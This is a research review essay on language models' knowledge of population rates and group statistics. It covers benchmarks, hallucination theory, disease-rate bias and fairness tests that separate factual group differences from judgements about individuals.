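Afolabi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 questions in English about each African country, 6,689 in all. Most of the statistical answers come directly from the World Bank and Demographic and Health Surveys databases, so this larger set doesn't depend on one Nigerian report.

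| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 96% |
| Politics | 642 | 98% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26% |

The overall score was 40%, ranging from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. It was low mostly because so many of the questions were statistical. If the three subjects had counted equally, the same answers would have scored 73%. A factuality benchmark made up of capitals, leaders and landmarks would make the model's knowledge of Africa look very good.

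The difference between 96% and 26% reflects both missing knowledge and a stricter standard for numbers. A question about a percentage has dozens of plausible answers, compared with a few for a question about a capital, and the grader accepts only those very close to the reference. The model may therefore have some idea of African rates despite scoring 26%. The gap between the two kinds of questions in *LocalBench* has the same two causes. Strictness alone can't account for the results, though, because the leading models did far better on similar figures for the UK and the US.

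Reliable sources also disagree. Afolabi and colleagues note that the World Bank's fertility rates differ from those in national survey reports, and they use one source for each statistic to keep countries comparable. If that source gives a rate of 4.8 and a model has learned 4.5 from the other, the grader would probably mark the model wrong, although its relative error is only about 0.06. The team has released all the answers, so other researchers could mark them again by their distance from the source's figure and count the near misses.

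Afolabi and colleagues think models miss these figures because official statistics are mostly in the tables of PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. They expect that looking up the tables would help more than further training. The older tests partly support this. In *WorldBench*, adding internet search to a Cohere model reduced its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and nearly eliminated the gap between income groups. In *LocalBench*, search raised GPT-4.1's numerical score from 6.2% to 15.5% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged.

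### The objection that every rate is a fact

These tests suggest an objection to the distinction between factual and population knowledge. Nigeria's fertility rate is as much a fact about Nigeria as the name of its capital. Someone has measured and published it, so an answer can be checked against the published figure. The same is true of the share of 45-year-old women who have diabetes. If every population rate is a fact, then population knowledge is just a lot of factual knowledge.

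One reply is that there are far too many rates for anyone to have published them all. For example, a question about the rate of diabetes in the United States in a single year can specify sex, age (six bands), education (five levels), income (five levels) and race (five categories), or leave any of these out. That gives 3 × 7 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 4,536 different rates, including the national one. Adding four bands of body mass index and whether the person smokes brings the total to 68,040, and the 45-year-old with fatigue is asking for just one of these.

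Plečko and colleagues faced the same growth in numbers. They tested the closed OpenAI models only on the 63 multi-trait tasks that needed at most 250 queries each. Because each subgroup takes one query, the other 31 tasks together involve more than 7,750 rates for a handful of outcomes.

Statistical agencies publish tables for only a small part of such a list. Many of the remaining subgroups contain too few respondents to give a reliable rate, which is why Plečko and colleagues estimated theirs with a prediction program. Another competent statistician could get somewhat different figures from the same survey. Each subgroup with anyone in it still has a true rate, but there is no agreed answer for a quiz to use.

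The product of any two whole numbers is also a fact, but a test limited to the times tables would be a poor test of multiplication because the answers can be memorised. Someone who can multiply will get 347 × 86 right without having seen it before. Similarly, a model that had learned how diabetes rates vary with age, sex and weight could give a reasonable estimate for a combination that no table contains, while one that had only memorised published figures would have to guess.

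Plečko and colleagues make a similar distinction in describing an experiment that tested whether models could learn rates through further training on examples of individuals. They had another model write 2,500 short life stories from each of two surveys, including one about a 22-year-old bookshop worker who had never tried marijuana. They decided against training on summary statistics because this would "embed factual knowledge" instead of the probabilistic knowledge they meant to test.

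This remark makes the kind of knowledge depend on how a model acquired it, which the benchmark can't measure, since a model that had memorised every rate in the answer key would get full marks. The remark is more useful as a prediction about new questions. Researchers could train a model on the rates for some subgroups and test it on combinations they had left out. A model that did well only on the rates it had seen would have learned a list of facts, while one that also did well on the left-out combinations would have learned something about how the trait varies across the population.

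The objection still holds for any single rate that someone has published and defined precisely. Women made up 21.9% of US computer science bachelor's graduates in 2020–21, and that figure is as reasonable a quiz question as a country's capital. For such a question, the two kinds of test differ only in that a factual test marks the answer right or wrong, while a population test scores how close it is.

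A population benchmark can contain questions that a model could answer by recall. A model could score highly on Plečko and colleagues' five tasks about arrests, occupations and college degrees by having memorised the online tables, so a high score would be weak evidence that it knows rates that nobody has published.

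## What models know about populations, and why factual recall does not supply it

On questions that combine several traits, every model that Plečko and colleagues tested did worse than a person could do with a list of eight national averages. The best scores were well above zero, so the models had some population knowledge, and newer models seem to have more. It is harder to explain what limits this knowledge. Models learn from text, and several experiments help show where errors arise between that text and a correct rate.

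### Scores on the US population benchmark

Most of the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 7B, Phi-4 and a 32B version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The table gives the best average scores among them. A score of 100 means the model matched the survey, and 0 means it did no better than a rule that needs hardly any knowledge.

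| | One trait (75 tasks) | Two to five traits (94 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-letter probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probabilities | 41 | 33 |

Statisticians would expect added traits to make the task harder. Plečko and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Charles Stone on learning an unknown smooth relationship from examples. With n examples and d traits, the error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to

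n^(−1/(2 + d))

Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many examples with one trait and 128 times as many with five.

The scores don't clearly show this effect. They don't fall steadily as the number of traits rises from two to five, and the difference between the table's columns has other possible causes. None of the tasks with several traits use the sources on which the models did best: census data, arrests, occupations and college degrees. These tasks also all have yes-or-no outcomes, which makes the zero point stricter.

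More direct evidence on combined traits comes from models that play survey respondents. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares models' answers with Pew survey results for every trait, pair and triple of traits that at least 20 respondents shared. According to the paper, the answers reflect only one or two of the traits in the description. A model that answered this way would ignore at least two of the four traits in the 45-year-old's question about diabetes.

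Three of the four sources on which models did best are the ones with online tables that a model could have memorised. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in Llama 3 8B and Phi-4. A model that had memorised a question with its answer should be unusually certain of that answer and score well on it, but they found no relation between certainty and score. This is weak evidence that the models had not memorised the tables, because a model could have learned the FBI's figures from a web page without seeing the benchmark's questions.

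The two closed models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were tested on 63 of the 94 tasks with several traits. Both scored higher than the open-weight models, but neither reached the mean baseline, which averaged 46. That baseline uses only the national rate for each of the eight outcomes. If it were the zero point of the scale, all the models would score close to zero.

The comparison somewhat favors the mean baseline, which uses the exact average from the survey that supplies the answers. A model that learned the national diabetes rate from another survey would start at a disadvantage. A model can also lose to the baseline even if it has learned how groups differ. In the earlier example with true rates of 10% and 30%, a model that answered 25% and 45% would have the difference exactly right but score 25 to the baseline's 50, because both answers are 15 points too high.

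### Whether models "do not contain" this knowledge

Plečko and colleagues write in their abstract that language models "do not contain knowledge on *observational* distributions". In their results section, they say more cautiously that scores above zero suggest some access to this knowledge. The cautious claim is better supported, because luck can produce a few positive scores when every negative one counts as zero, but it could hardly produce an average of 41 over 75 tasks. The claim in the abstract is also about language models in general, while the experiments cover nine models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small.

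The wording matters because Plečko and colleagues base a causal argument on it. They rely on the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which builds on Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening. Neither observed frequencies nor causal assumptions alone determine the effects of an intervention. For example, someone who knows that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes still can't work out how many cases an exercise programme would prevent without knowing how common diabetes is among the people who join.

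From this they conclude that models' knowledge of interventions is limited too, and they question recent methods that use language models to improve the analysis of experiments. The theorem gives only modest support for that conclusion. It implies that a model whose observed frequencies differ from the true ones isn't guaranteed to get interventions right. But even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would remove the guarantee, so the theorem can't show how wrong the model will be. A model can also learn an effect directly, for example from the published report of a clinical trial, without knowing how many people take the drug.

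### Evidence from newer models

No paper appears to have rerun the benchmark on the frontier models of 2026. The closest substitute is a European test. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national answers to a survey question, so they did not need to know the national rate, and asked how one group, such as an age band, had answered. The models therefore start from the mean baseline, and the test measures how much they can improve on it.

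In a sample of opinion-survey results, 382 differences between a group and its country were too large to be sampling noise. The Claude models scored 79% to 83% on predicting the direction of these differences, with half credit for repeating the national figure. When their estimates differed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

The sizes of their adjustments were also useful. On 2,145 more recent group results, the models' average total variation distance from the survey was 0.037 to 0.039, compared with 0.051 for the national figure. On a scale where the mean baseline scores zero, they would score between 23 and 26. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would score about zero on a scale like this, but those two models had to supply the national rate themselves and answered different questions.

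Some of this may be recall, because 85% of those results repeat a question from an earlier round of the same survey. Adding a group's previous gap to the new national figure gave a distance of 0.041, nearly as good as the Claude models' distances. Imam founded a company that sells a rival model, so he has no motive to exaggerate how well Claude did.

Other tests from 2026 show that accuracy varies a lot by subject. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* compares survey answers that GPT and Gemini models generated for Colorado and Mississippi with real data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, averaged 0.000 for sex, 0.010 for age and 0.045 for income, but 0.129 for health insurance. The models underestimated how many people had no insurance. They generally captured the broad differences between the states, such as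 Colorado's higher incomes and education levels.

Models also struggle with small areas. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and several older models on the population and median household income of census tracts in and around Chicago, and of the smaller block groups inside them. The estimates for the block groups didn't add up to the estimates for the tracts, so newer models can still give figures that no single population could produce.

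### How many people an estimate is worth

A score out of 100 depends on where the testers set zero. Two research teams have used a more concrete unit, the amount of real data that would be as useful as the model.

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for 178 averages and shares that nobody is likely to have published. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. They calculated the true values from datasets on health (NHANES), jobs (Glassdoor) and company finance (PitchBook). They chose the conditions that define each group at random, and each condition had to change the average by at least 5%. Models answered with a range of plausible values, and its centre counted as the estimate.

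The baseline was an estimate from a small random sample of the same subgroup. For a share, the calculation treats all values as equally likely at the start, so if k out of five people have a condition, the estimated rate is (k + 1)/7. When the true rate is 30%, this estimate is off by about 12 percentage points on average, so it isn't hard to beat.

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is about as accurate as one based on five samples. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that Llama did worse than the others, which performed similarly. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's.

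| Sample size | Health | Company finance | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 22% |
| 20 | 47% | 49% | 13% |
| 30 | 38% | 51% | 9% |

Only the health column is about people's traits, and its results are more favourable to the model than the summary. The model's health estimates are more accurate than those from a sample of ten people more than half the time, and more accurate than those from twenty people slightly less than half the time. By this count, they are worth a sample of between ten and twenty people. Average error gives a lower value because it also reflects the size of the misses. In company finance, sample size makes almost no difference, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so thirty companies are not much better than five for estimating an average.

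On health questions, adding o4-mini's estimate to data from five people gave a better result than the data alone 70% of the time. With data from thirty people, it did so 50% of the time, so the estimate no longer helped.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, made a similar comparison for predictions about individuals. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents to the 2021 Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households, and asked it to predict each person's wage, housing, drinking or smoking. Each description covered more than a dozen traits, including age, job, state, health and religion. The survey data came out after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

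They then trained ordinary prediction programs on larger and larger samples of the same survey. The equivalent sample size is the smallest number of respondents at which a program does at least as well as the language model:

N* = min { N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM) }

Here e(N) is the program's average error after training on N respondents, and e(LLM) is the language model's error. The table gives the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for two kinds of program.

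| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 590 to 676 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 dollars (root mean square) | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 |

GPT-4 made about as many mistakes on smoking as on home ownership, but its predictions about smoking were no more useful than data from one respondent. Most people don't smoke, so a program that always answers "no" has a low error rate without using any information about who smokes. An error rate is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless it is compared with a baseline.

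The values of five and six hundred differ so much mainly because they come from comparisons with different kinds of data. Renda and colleagues draw their five people from the subgroup being estimated. Gao and colleagues draw respondents from the whole survey, and the program must estimate from them how every trait relates to the outcome. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population, it takes about 500 randomly chosen people to find five members. An estimate as informative as data from five members could therefore be as informative as data from hundreds of people in a general survey.

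The targets also differ, since an estimate of a group average has to be close to a number, while a prediction about home ownership only has to be "own" or "rent". The subject matters at least as much. The same model with the same method was equivalent to 600 respondents on housing and 20 on wages, so no single number of respondents can summarise what a model knows about a population.

### What a model gains by fitting its text

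A model that predicts text well assigns each statement roughly the probability it has in real writing. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that such a model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their theorem predates the rare-birthday argument described earlier.

One of their examples is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Like birthdays, such details follow no rule and often appear only once. If half the documents in a training set each contain a detail that appears nowhere else, then by a standard statistical estimate, about half the details in the next batch of documents will be new. To predict that batch well, a model has to give about half its probability to details that weren't in its training set. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones,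 and false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

In its simplest form, the theorem puts a lower limit on the hallucination rate H, the share of the model's statements that are false:

H ≥ M − C − 300 · F/W − 7/√n

M is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, and C measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in the text. F is the number of true facts, W the number of similar false statements, and n the number of documents. The limit holds with at least 99% probability. With a million documents, a million false statements for each true one, M = 0.5 and C = 0.1, at least 39% of the model's statements about such details will be false.

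The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that no unseen detail is far more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala also stress that hallucination isn't inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though the model then fits the text less well. There is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly or that follow from a rule, such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about unseen details, the general version of the limit is uninformative once the training set is large enough. In the tests on real models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the weights of M and C vary a lot with the model and the data. The formula explains why errors occur but doesn't predict the error rate of a particular product.

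The theorem matters for population knowledge because it separates true statements from accurate proportions. A model could write a thousand false sentences about lunch and still get the share of sandwiches exactly right. A model could also correctly recall what thousands of famous people did for a living and still be unable to estimate how common those jobs are, because people who get written about aren't typical.

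But the theorem doesn't explain low population scores. A model that fits its text perfectly would reproduce the proportions in the text. If those matched the proportions in the population, the model's population knowledge would be excellent.

### Text counts and disease rates

Proportions in text often don't match those in the population. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often words for each racial or ethnic group appeared near the names of 89 diseases in The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. Words for white people had the highest count for 87 of the diseases. But for the 15 diseases with usable national survey data, Indigenous people often had the highest actual rate.

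The Pythia and Mamba models were trained only on The Pile, so their results show what models learn from such text. Chen and colleagues measured the probability these models assigned to sentences linking a disease to a group, and used it to rank the groups for each disease. They compared the rankings with the survey using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. For Pythia and Mamba models of every size, τ was close to 0. Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 models did no better, with a median of −0.05 and a maximum of 0.33.

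The wording of the templates may explain part of this poor result. One template, "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", is about which group makes up most of the patients, while the survey ranks groups by their rate of disease. If group A is 60% of the population with a rate of 10%, and group B is 1% with a rate of 15%, A has forty times as many patients although B has the higher rate. A model trained on both facts could complete the template correctly and still contradict the survey ranking. The text counts have the same problem, since a large group will appear often whatever its rate.

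*Cross-Care* gives good evidence that counting words is a bad way to estimate disease rates, but only weak evidence that word counts cause the models' errors. The rankings of Pythia and Mamba usually agreed better with the text than with the survey, especially for sex, but agreement on which racial or ethnic group came first was generally poor. The larger models followed the text less closely on sex than the smaller ones did. In the text, Indigenous people had the second-lowest count for 86 of the 89 diseases, but the models ranked Hispanic people second-lowest for almost all of them.

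Qwen1.5 models most often ranked Asian people first when sentences about the United States were in English or Chinese, and Black people first when they were in Spanish or French. The right answer was the same in every language, so the difference suggests that the training text matters in some way.

To check whether fairness training makes models less likely to use rates they have learned, Plečko and colleagues compared the 118 tasks that mention sex or race with the 51 that don't. Most models did slightly better on the tasks that don't, but scores were low on both sets. The two sets also cover different questions, so even the small difference may have another cause. In *Cross-Care*, additional training changed which groups Llama 2 70B favoured without bringing its rankings closer to the survey.

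### Training on a representative sample

If unrepresentative text were the only problem, training on representative text should fix it. Plečko and colleagues tested this with the life stories described earlier, using 2,500 based on the drug-use survey and 2,500 based on the BRFSS health survey. The proportions in each set of stories match those in its survey. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories and kept the version of each model that best predicted stories it hadn't seen.

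For drug use, Llama's stated probabilities improved on six of the ten one-trait tasks and Mistral's on three. On the 33 tasks with several traits, both models scored zero before and after the training. For health, Llama's stated probabilities improved on four one-trait tasks, but their score fell to zero on another. Mistral's improved on one and got worse on three. Neither model's stated probabilities improved on any health task with several traits.

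Scores based on the answer-letter probabilities hardly improved on the drug-use tasks. On the health tasks, Mistral improved somewhat, while Llama lost much of its score on tasks where it had done fairly well. Plečko and colleagues had expected a larger gain in these probabilities, because the stories teach a model what usually comes next instead of stating percentages.

The small number of stories explains only part of this. A subgroup making up 2% of the sample would have 50 stories, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. But 2,500 stories are enough to estimate a national rate to within about two points, so a model that learned only the overall rates could have come close to the mean baseline. The models didn't turn the stories into rates they could output when prompted.

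This counts against the idea that representative text is enough, at least for two small models and one way of training them. It doesn't show that models can't learn rates, because the stories look nothing like the test questions and the models began to memorise individual stories early in training. The prompt printed in the paper also mistakenly lists last month's alcohol use twice, the second time with the respondent's answer about cigarettes, which may have put errors into some of the drug-use stories.

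Training on the rates themselves has worked better. Imam trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, then tested it on 278 questions he had removed from the training data. Given the national figure, the model's predictions were an average distance of 0.045 from the true group results. Using the national figure as the prediction for every group gave a distance of 0.056, and a statistical model that added each group's typical deviation gave 0.051. An earlier version trained on less data gave 0.054.

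These questions weren't in the training set, so the model can't have recalled the answers. It seems to have learned something general about how groups differ. The gain is small, though, and nearly all the questions come from survey series the model had trained on. Imam sells the model and hasn't released its weights or named its data sources, so nobody else can reproduce the result.

### Searching for the rates and reading them from a prompt

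Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web search, so that it could look up rates instead of having to remember them, on 11 tasks where it had scored zero without search. It scored zero again on all 11. Eight of the tasks are about marijuana use, two are about health insurance and one is about cigarettes, each broken down by some combination of age, sex, race and education.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the scoring is so strict for rates near 50% that it could hide a large improvement. If 47% of a group has tried marijuana and searching the web changed the model's answer from 30% to 43%, its error would fall from 17 points to 4, but its score would still be zero. Similarly, most Americans have health insurance, so the baseline that answers 100% for everyone is hard to beat.

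The searches may also have found nothing useful. Plečko and colleagues don't report which pages GPT-4.1 retrieved, and ready-made tables for combinations such as education, sex and race are scarce. Even with web access, GPT-4.1 didn't beat the baselines on these tasks. The experiment can't show whether search failed to find the rates or the model failed to use them, and it doesn't cover tasks where tables are easy to find.

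Guo and colleagues removed the search step by putting the evidence in the prompt. Their test, Text2DistBench, supplies 50 YouTube comments at a time. Other models labelled the comments by majority vote to produce the reference answers, and human checkers agreed with 95% of the labels.

The score is 1 minus the total variation distance. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.881, compared with 0.577 for an even guess, so it closed 72% of the gap between an even guess and a perfect score. Llama 3.3 70B closed 56% of it. The table shows GPT-5.1's results by question type.

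| | GPT-5.1 | Even guess | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.930 | 0.651 | 80% |
| Conditional | 0.865 | 0.594 | 67% |
| Joint | 0.847 | 0.485 | 70% |

GPT-5.1 has its lowest raw score on the joint questions, but these are also the hardest to guess correctly. In the table's scores adjusted for guessing, it does slightly worse on the conditional questions than on the joint ones. More reasoning improved its scores up to the medium setting, especially on the joint questions.

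GPT-5.1 can evidently read individual reports, combine them into shares and state the result as percentages, so trouble with percentages is probably not the main reason that strong models get population rates wrong. It may still be a cause for the older and smaller models in the US benchmark, since Qwen3-32B closed only about a quarter of the gap even when given all the comments.

Guo and colleagues also tested the models without the comments, giving them only background information about the film or song. The models still beat an even guess, although the releases were too recent to be in their training data, so they had apparently learned something about how audiences usually react. Adding the comments improved most of the estimates.

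Fifty comments fit easily into a prompt, but the responses to a national survey don't. Someone with the 45-year-old's question about diabetes doesn't have the survey data, and a web search may not find a table for her combination of age, sex, weight and smoking. But the individual BRFSS responses are public and include all four traits. A model that can run code could download them, select the respondents who match her description and calculate the weighted rate, though none of these experiments tested this.

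## Knowing group rates and judging individuals

An accurate rate describes a group, but people often want to know about one member or have to decide how to treat that person. Questions about the rate, the person and the decision can sound almost the same, and some fairness tests for language models don't distinguish between them. Research on these tests also helps answer whether training models to be fair makes them worse at stating rates, a question the population benchmarks left open.

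### The rate, the guess and the decision

In the invented town described earlier, 24% of adults aged 45 and over have diabetes, compared with 4% of younger adults. A survey can check these rates.

Someone who picks one of the older adults at random and knows nothing else about her should put her chance of having diabetes at 24%. That estimate should change with more information, and it is far too high if she had a normal blood sugar test last week. Even without the test, the best guess is that she doesn't have diabetes, because most people in her age group don't, even though their rate is six times that of the younger group.

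Deciding how to treat a person takes more than a probability. If 24% of people aged 45 and over have diabetes, a clinic could use that figure to offer them all free blood tests, and an employer could use it to turn away applicants of that age. Both policies would rely on the same accurate number, but most people would accept the clinic's and object to the employer's. The blood test is a small burden on patients and shows whether they have diabetes. A more accurate rate wouldn't make the employer's policy fairer. The employer turns away 76 people without diabetes for every 24 who have it, without checking which is which, and many of those with diabetes could do the job perfectly well.

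The same fact about groups can therefore support a good answer to one person and a bad answer to another. If a student asks whether 30-year-olds or 60-year-olds are more likely to have diabetes, "60-year-olds" is correct. If an employer asks whether to reject a 30-year-old or a 60-year-old applicant on health grounds, "the 60-year-old" relies on the same fact but is objectionable.

### Facts about groups and choices between people

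In *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness tests often mix up factual correctness with fair treatment. The results below come from the paper's first version, titled *Fact-or-Fair*.

They test each with its own set of questions. The "objective" queries are the ranking questions about US statistics described earlier, with two options for sex and four for race. The "subjective" queries describe an everyday situation and four invented people with random names, ages, sexes and races. In one, a supermarket security guard must judge which of the four is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. Huang and colleagues think a model should stay neutral in such cases by choosing at random.

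The factuality score is the share of answers that match the statistics. The entropy score measures how evenly a model's answers are spread over the groups:

E = −Σ(i) p(i) · log p(i) / log k

Here p(i) is the share of answers that pick group i, and k is the number of groups. The score is 1 if the model picks every group equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The table shows factuality on the objective queries and entropy on the subjective ones. A model that guessed would get 50% of the objective queries about sex right and 25% of those about race.

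| | Factuality, sex | Factuality, race | Entropy, sex | Entropy, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 55% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 97% | 47% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 97% | 44% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91% | 53% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

All six models answered most of the factual questions about sex correctly, but far fewer of those about race. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because there are more racial categories and organisations define them differently. When choosing between individuals, the models spread their answers almost evenly.

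High entropy is only weak evidence of fair judgement, though. Because the profiles are random, a model that always picked the first person on the list would also score close to 1. A model that moderately favoured one racial group, picking it 40% of the time and the other three 20% each, would score 0.96.

The results show this weakness. Huang and colleagues repeated the subjective queries after adding a sentence about a news report in which a person of a given race and sex had done something relevant, such as recovering from COVID-19. GPT-4o then picked someone of that race 40% of the time, when chance would be 25%, but its entropy score for race stayed at 0.94.

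Telling the models which groups had the highest and lowest rates had a larger effect. When asked who was most likely to fit the description, GPT-4o then picked a member of the highest-rate racial group about 50% of the time, and its entropy score fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The other models responded similarly. Their neutrality towards individuals therefore depended partly on not being given the statistics, which is a concern for any system that looks up population rates before it answers.

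Random choice isn't obviously the fair answer either. Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B shoplift, and a guard knows that one of two shoppers, an A and a B, has stolen something. A guard who always accuses the A will be right in about 67 of 100 such cases, and all 33 people wrongly accused will be As. A guard who tosses a coin will make more false accusations, about 50, but they will be spread over both groups, with about 33 Bs and 17 As wrongly accused. A decent guard would look for evidence and, if there was none, accuse nobody. The entropy score can't reflect that answer, because it is based only on which group a model picks.

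Huang and colleagues combine entropy with a second measure, which compares a model's answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the model gets the full fairness score even if its entropy is zero. For example, a model that always picked a man as both the most likely and the least likely shoplifter would get the full fairness score.

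### Whether factuality limits fairness

Huang and colleagues also prove that factuality and entropy trade off against each other. If a model answers a question with k options correctly in a share a of its replies, its entropy score can be at most

g = −[ a · log a + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a) / (k − 1) ) ] / log k

For a given factuality, the entropy is highest when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options and 70% factuality, each wrong option then gets 10% of the answers, and the entropy score is about 0.68. The maximum is 1 at 25% factuality and 0 at 100%.

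The proof correctly shows that, within a single set of answers, a model can't name the right group every time and also name all the groups equally often. But it doesn't rule out a model that names the right group when asked for a fact and chooses evenly among the groups when asked about individuals.

The published results show that the formula's limit on entropy doesn't hold when factuality is measured on objective queries and entropy on subjective ones. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective queries about sex correctly. With two options, the formula would limit its entropy to 0.26, but its entropy on the subjective queries was 0.97. All six models exceed the limit for sex, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo do for race, where their lower factuality makes the limit much looser.

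Each set of answers obeys the limit when taken separately. GPT-4o's entropy on the objective queries about sex was 0.03. On the subjective ones, its choices matched the group with the highest or lowest rate 54% of the time, which allows an entropy of up to 0.99. Huang and colleagues take the rise in fairness and fall in factuality from the objective to the subjective queries as confirmation of the trade-off. One would also expect this change from a model that can tell a question about a rate from a question about a person, and such a model would not be trading factuality for fairness.

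The conflict is real when a single request could be about either the group or the individuals. Suppose someone asks a model for a hundred short stories about a US computer science graduate, without saying whether the characters should reflect the actual graduates. Matching the class of 2020–21 would take about 78 men and 22 women, which gives an entropy of 0.76. An even split would raise the entropy to 1 but misrepresent the class. The model has to choose, and it can't work out from population knowledge which one the user wants.

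Context sometimes determines whether a picture should show a variety of people. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's image generator after users found that it drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Variety may be a reasonable aim when the request is for an unspecified graduate, but it was a poor one for German soldiers in the 1940s.

### Fairness tests that reward ignoring groups

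Besides descriptive and normative benchmarks, Wang and colleagues distinguish a third kind of fairness benchmark, the correlation benchmark. Correlation benchmarks test for associations without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One example has a model complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" and compares the jobs. The hundred stories would belong in this category.

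Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. These included 19 correlation benchmarks, 7 descriptive ones and 6 normative ones. None of the 37 was a descriptive benchmark that required a model to recognise a real difference between groups. A model that had learned to deny every such difference could therefore have done well on the same 32 benchmarks.

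To fill this gap, they wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half.

| Test | Kind | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religion |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | Descriptive | Whether US law allows different treatment |
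| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group could claim persecution |
| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about a person is more harmful |
| Phrases | Normative | Which phrase is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Which group a profession should recruit more |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a costume or activity |

Only the religion and occupation tests are about population rates. The occupation test measures knowledge of rates in US labour statistics, while the affirmative action test measures decisions based on the same kind of statistics. If a minority makes up 12% of all workers but less than 9% of a well-paid occupation, the correct answer is to make more effort to recruit from that minority. Someone who knew the exact share but opposed affirmative action would get this wrong. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each normative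 test, accept that users may not share it, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

A model might also do well on the affirmative action test without knowing any rates. The correct answer names a group for every occupation in the test that pays more than 1.25 times the median wage, and for none of the others, which all pay less than 0.85 times the median. A model would therefore get most of the questions right if it always favoured the minority for well-paid jobs and neither group for badly paid ones.

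Wang and colleagues use two measures. DiffAware is the share of real differences that a model identifies correctly. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model favoured a group when it should have treated both alike. Suppose a model identifies 600 of 1,000 differences and wrongly favours a group in 200 of another 1,000 questions, where it should treat the groups the same. Its DiffAware is 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.33 on both. Both measures are needed because a model could raise its DiffAware score just by answering "neither" less often.

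They tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular earlier fairness benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Scores on these tests can vary widely with the prompt, however. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on the occupation test ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 across 22 combinations of prompts. The facts and the model were the same each time, so a low score with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

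### Prompts that ask for less bias

Developers and users sometimes try to make a model fairer by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of their larger models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. Scores fell on both the normative and descriptive tests, but much more on the normative ones. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer "neither sex" after being told to be fair.

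The asylum test was the exception. Wang and colleagues suspect the prompts made models more willing to accept that one religious group had a claim, instead of denying that either did.

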